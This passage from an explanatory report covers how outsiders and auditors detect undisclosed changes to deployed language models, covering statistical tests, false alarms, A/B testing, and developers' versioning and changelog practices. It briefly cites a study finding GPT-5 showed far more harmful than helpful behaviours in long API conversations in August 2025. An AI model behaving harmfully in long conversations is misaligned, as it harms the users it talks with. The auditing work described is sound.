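*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed how text-based tests fail. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's were right only about half the time. When only 20% of the answers came from the altered model, Gao's test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an unchanged model. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 16% of requests, so this test would probably have missed it. Differences in serving software can also cause false alarms,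 and a provider that wants to hide a swap can evade some of the tests.

### What an alarm means

A null test, which compares a model with itself, may underestimate chance variation if both runs happen on the same afternoon. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that chatbots' scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on one day. The models may have drifted, but the question order also changed daily, which could explain the difference. A sound baseline repeats identical prompts over several days.

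Frequent testing adds false alarms, just as testing many categories does. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results are independent, though they often aren't because each check reuses some of the previous one's data. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), a statistics paper on monitoring in general, recommends using simulations to set the threshold for the whole monitoring period. Kaplan argues that anyone who reports no change should also state how large a change the test could have missed.

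If a company A/B tests a new version on 5% of accounts, an auditor with one account will probably never see it. With 20 randomly assigned accounts, the chance that at least one gets the new version is about 64%. The auditor should analyse each account separately, since pooling the answers would dilute the signal, as in Cai's experiment.

Even a real change may be harmless. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text. Their method also can't distinguish an update to the model from an update to the servers. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

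The company may also have reviewed the change already. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in long conversations through the API in August 2025, and roughly the reverse in early October. Kaplan points out that the tests used an alias, so the researchers may have detected OpenAI's 3 October update, which the company later documented.

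For these reasons, outsiders should treat an alarm as a reason to ask the company whether the model changed. An auditor inside the company can check the logs. Suppose internal monitoring raises 12 alarms that persist on retesting, and the logs explain nine. The other three are either false alarms or unlogged changes, and are few enough to investigate individually.

### What version names and changelogs reveal

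Fixed snapshots, dated names and changelogs make outside checks much easier. An auditor can test a snapshot repeatedly and use the changelog to see which alarms already have an explanation. Abraham and Bucknall checked how well nine AI developers provide these basics.

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offer versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
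| Publish a central list of which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Mark safety-relevant changes in the notes | 2 of 9 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model answering is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |
| Say which snapshot runs the chatbot app | 0 of 7 |

A developer can publish a safety report without showing which version of the model it covers. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't identify which snapshot OpenAI tested.

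Abraham and Bucknall also propose measuring a "coverage gap", the share of deployed versions that have no changelog entry. For outsiders, this would be the equivalent of matching logs with the register. They haven't calculated it because that would require monitoring the services continuously for a long time, but the cheap tests now make such monitoring affordable for some services.

A dated model name doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to make investment decisions about start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and the same 5,400 a year later. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.005$), though no single bias had clearly changed after the strictest statistical correction.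 A repeat five weeks later found no further detectable change. OpenAI says it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but nobody outside the company knows whether such an adjustment caused the change. The change could have come after 2025, so the finding is compatible with the lack of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints that year.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) states that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". In that study, one measure of a model's bias halved between June and August while a related measure stayed the same. Researchers should therefore keep the date and the full answers as well as the model's name.

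Saved answers matter more because snapshots disappear. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later, and OpenAI will shut that snapshot down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated policy for such models is six months. Facchini also noted that the model's responses did not disclose Google's redirect of gemini-3.7-flash.

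Changes are hardest to detect in consumer apps. Testing OpenAI's chat-latest alias doesn't cover ChatGPT's system prompt, memory, router or filters, and a person using the app may be in an A/B test without knowing it. Outsiders can't select last month's version to compare with today's, but they can save the app's answers to a fixed set of prompts on several new accounts and repeat this every week. However, six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid or may discourage independent benchmarking.
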